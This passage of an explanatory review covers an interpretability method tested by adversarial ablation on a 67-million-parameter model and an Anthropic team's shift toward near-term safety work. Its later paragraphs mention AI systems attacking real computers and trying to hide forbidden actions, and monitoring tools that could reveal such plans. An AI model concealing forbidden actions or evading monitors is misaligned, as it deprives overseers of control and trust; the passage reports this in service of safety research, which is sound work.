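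Training favours decompositions that use few pieces per token, but it also requires the output to stay the same when the pieces marked as unnecessary are removed in different combinations. Suppose piece A adds 2 to a logit and piece B subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes all the unnecessary pieces together could leave both out of the circuit. Removing A alone lowers the logit by 2, so a test that tries different combinations requires the circuit to include both pieces, which makes it larger.

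There are too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample some at random and use an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones. They call the second method adversarial ablation, and it can also remove pieces partially.

They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 at each token position. Keeping only the pieces marked as important for each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. But the output changed much more when the optimiser had longer to search for harmful removals.

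| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The figure of 205 therefore applies only to a fairly weak adversary. To withstand a stronger one, the circuit would have to include more of these pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness would be desirable, so users of the method still have to decide how strict to be.

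Most pieces in the attention layers span several heads. In the second layer, a query piece and a key piece combine to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Even attending to the previous token, which researchers usually attribute to individual heads, is distributed across heads in this model. "Attend to the previous token" can therefore be a useful description of a job even if no single head performs it alone.

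The method used fewer active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way to reach the same accuracy. That advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective, though transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training. So far, the detailed evidence comes from one small model.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the earlier goal as dividing models into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

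One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that actual misbehaviour needs investigating, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was representing when it acted, even if they cannot trace the whole circuit.

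Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal, arguing that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding mechanisms helps them work out what is really happening in a model.

Urgent safety needs would be a reason to change priorities even if every known circuit were correct, so Anthropic's decision does not refute the evidence for primitives. A full explanation of a model would need a correct list of common parts, the connections between them, and an account of everything outside the known circuits. Monitoring can be useful without a full explanation. For example, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text could reveal a plan to hide a forbidden action without identifying the heads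 or neurons that produced the plan.
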